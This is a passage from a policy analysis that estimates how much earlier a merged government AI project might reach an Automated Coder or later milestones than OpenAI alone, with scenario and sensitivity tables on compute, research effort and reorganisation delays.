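The average is also based on the assumption that the project splits its chips between training and experiments in the same proportions as OpenAI would have. Compute for each use then grows by the same factor, and no chip is counted toward both.

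The merged project and OpenAI on its own would both need a training run before better software could improve a model, so we subtract only the extra time that the merged project needs. Berg and Ho suggest that the trials needed before a much larger run may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human work to train than expected.

### Three cases

The cases below assume that OpenAI's compute would have tripled each year without a merger and that the pool grows just as fast. OpenAI's compute recently grew fourfold, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. All the head starts are for two years after the merger.

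| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Three months at OpenAI's speed | Six months at half OpenAI's speed | A year at half OpenAI's speed |
| Research effort afterwards, relative to OpenAI's | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Head start in software | 10.6 months | 5.0 months | −0.4 months |
| Size of the main run, relative to OpenAI's | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Head start in training compute | 15.1 months | 10.0 months | 0 |
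| Weighted average | 12.4 months | 7.0 months | −0.3 months |
| Extra delay to the main run | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| **Head start in capability** | **11 months** | **5 months** | **−3 months** |

The middle case assumes that some of rivals' findings already reach OpenAI, and that half of the other labs' chips are hard to use in one training run. In the unfavourable case, none of the other labs' chips can join the run, and moving staff to a secure site delays it. The research effort of 1.2 reflects the bureaucracy and loss of innovation that, according to Forethought, might outweigh the gain from pooled compute.

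The delays to the main run are guesses. The lengths of the reorganisation are also guesses, though Google's took at least a year and Meta had a competitive model in less than a year.

The setback from reorganisation shrinks over time. In the middle case, half a year at half speed reduces the project's software head start by 3.3 months after one year, 1.4 months after two years and 0.3 months after four. The lost effort is never recovered, but it becomes small next to the much larger effort of later years. This holds only if the project recovers fully. If good researchers leave permanently or management stays poor, m is lower in every later year too.

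### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case, which gives 5.0 months.

| Assumption | Less favourable value | Head start | More favourable value | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort after reorganisation | 1.2 | 2.8 months | 2.2 | 7.7 months |
| Size of the main run | Same as OpenAI's, with no extra delay | 3.0 months | 4 times OpenAI's | 7.1 months |
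| Extra delay to the main run | 4 months | 3.0 months | None | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's yearly compute growth without a merger | Fourfold | 4.0 months | Twofold | 7.9 months |
| Reorganisation | A year at half speed | 3.7 months | None | 5.9 months |

No single change in the table turns the head start into a delay, but two or three unfavourable changes together could. Research effort matters most, and its number has the weakest evidence. The size of the main run matters nearly as much, and engineers could learn a lot about it before a merger by testing whether the labs' sites can train one model together.

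Compute growth may well slow, which would help the minister. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives as one reason that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather fund tenfold steps and check the returns before each one.

### Merging shortly before automation or years before it

The time saved also depends on how soon OpenAI would have reached the goal without a merger. One such goal is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

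A simple calculation in the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives about the same date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028. The update also finds that real progress is running at about 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

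If the minister merged the labs now, OpenAI might therefore have been six months to a year and a half away from reaching this milestone on its own. The table shows the three cases for goals six months, a year and a half, and three years away.

| Time OpenAI alone would need | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month earlier | 1 month later | 6 months later |
| 18 months | 8 months earlier | 3 months earlier | 4 months later |
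| 36 months | 11 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 2 months later |

A merger six months before the milestone saves almost no time even in the favourable case, because the project can't finish a larger training run in time. In the middle case, the project is still recovering from the reorganisation when the six months end. The minister would lose time by merging the labs that late, unless the goal was something further off, such as superintelligence.

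Automation also raises the value of extra chips by making coding labour abundant and experiments scarce. But Lifland expects that projects with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. This shift, which the AI Futures Model leaves out, would make pooled chips less valuable.

Some steps may also take a fixed time regardless of compute. Halstead, who contributed to the August update, allowed for unknown delays of this kind by giving a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at almost everything. Suppose OpenAI alone would take twelve months to get from one to the other, and the merged project would be 1.6 times as fast on every step that isn't fixed. The merger would save four and a half months if no steps were fixed, but only a little over two months if fixed steps took up six of the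 twelve.

An early merger gives the head start more time to grow, but only if the government keeps buying chips as fast as OpenAI would have.
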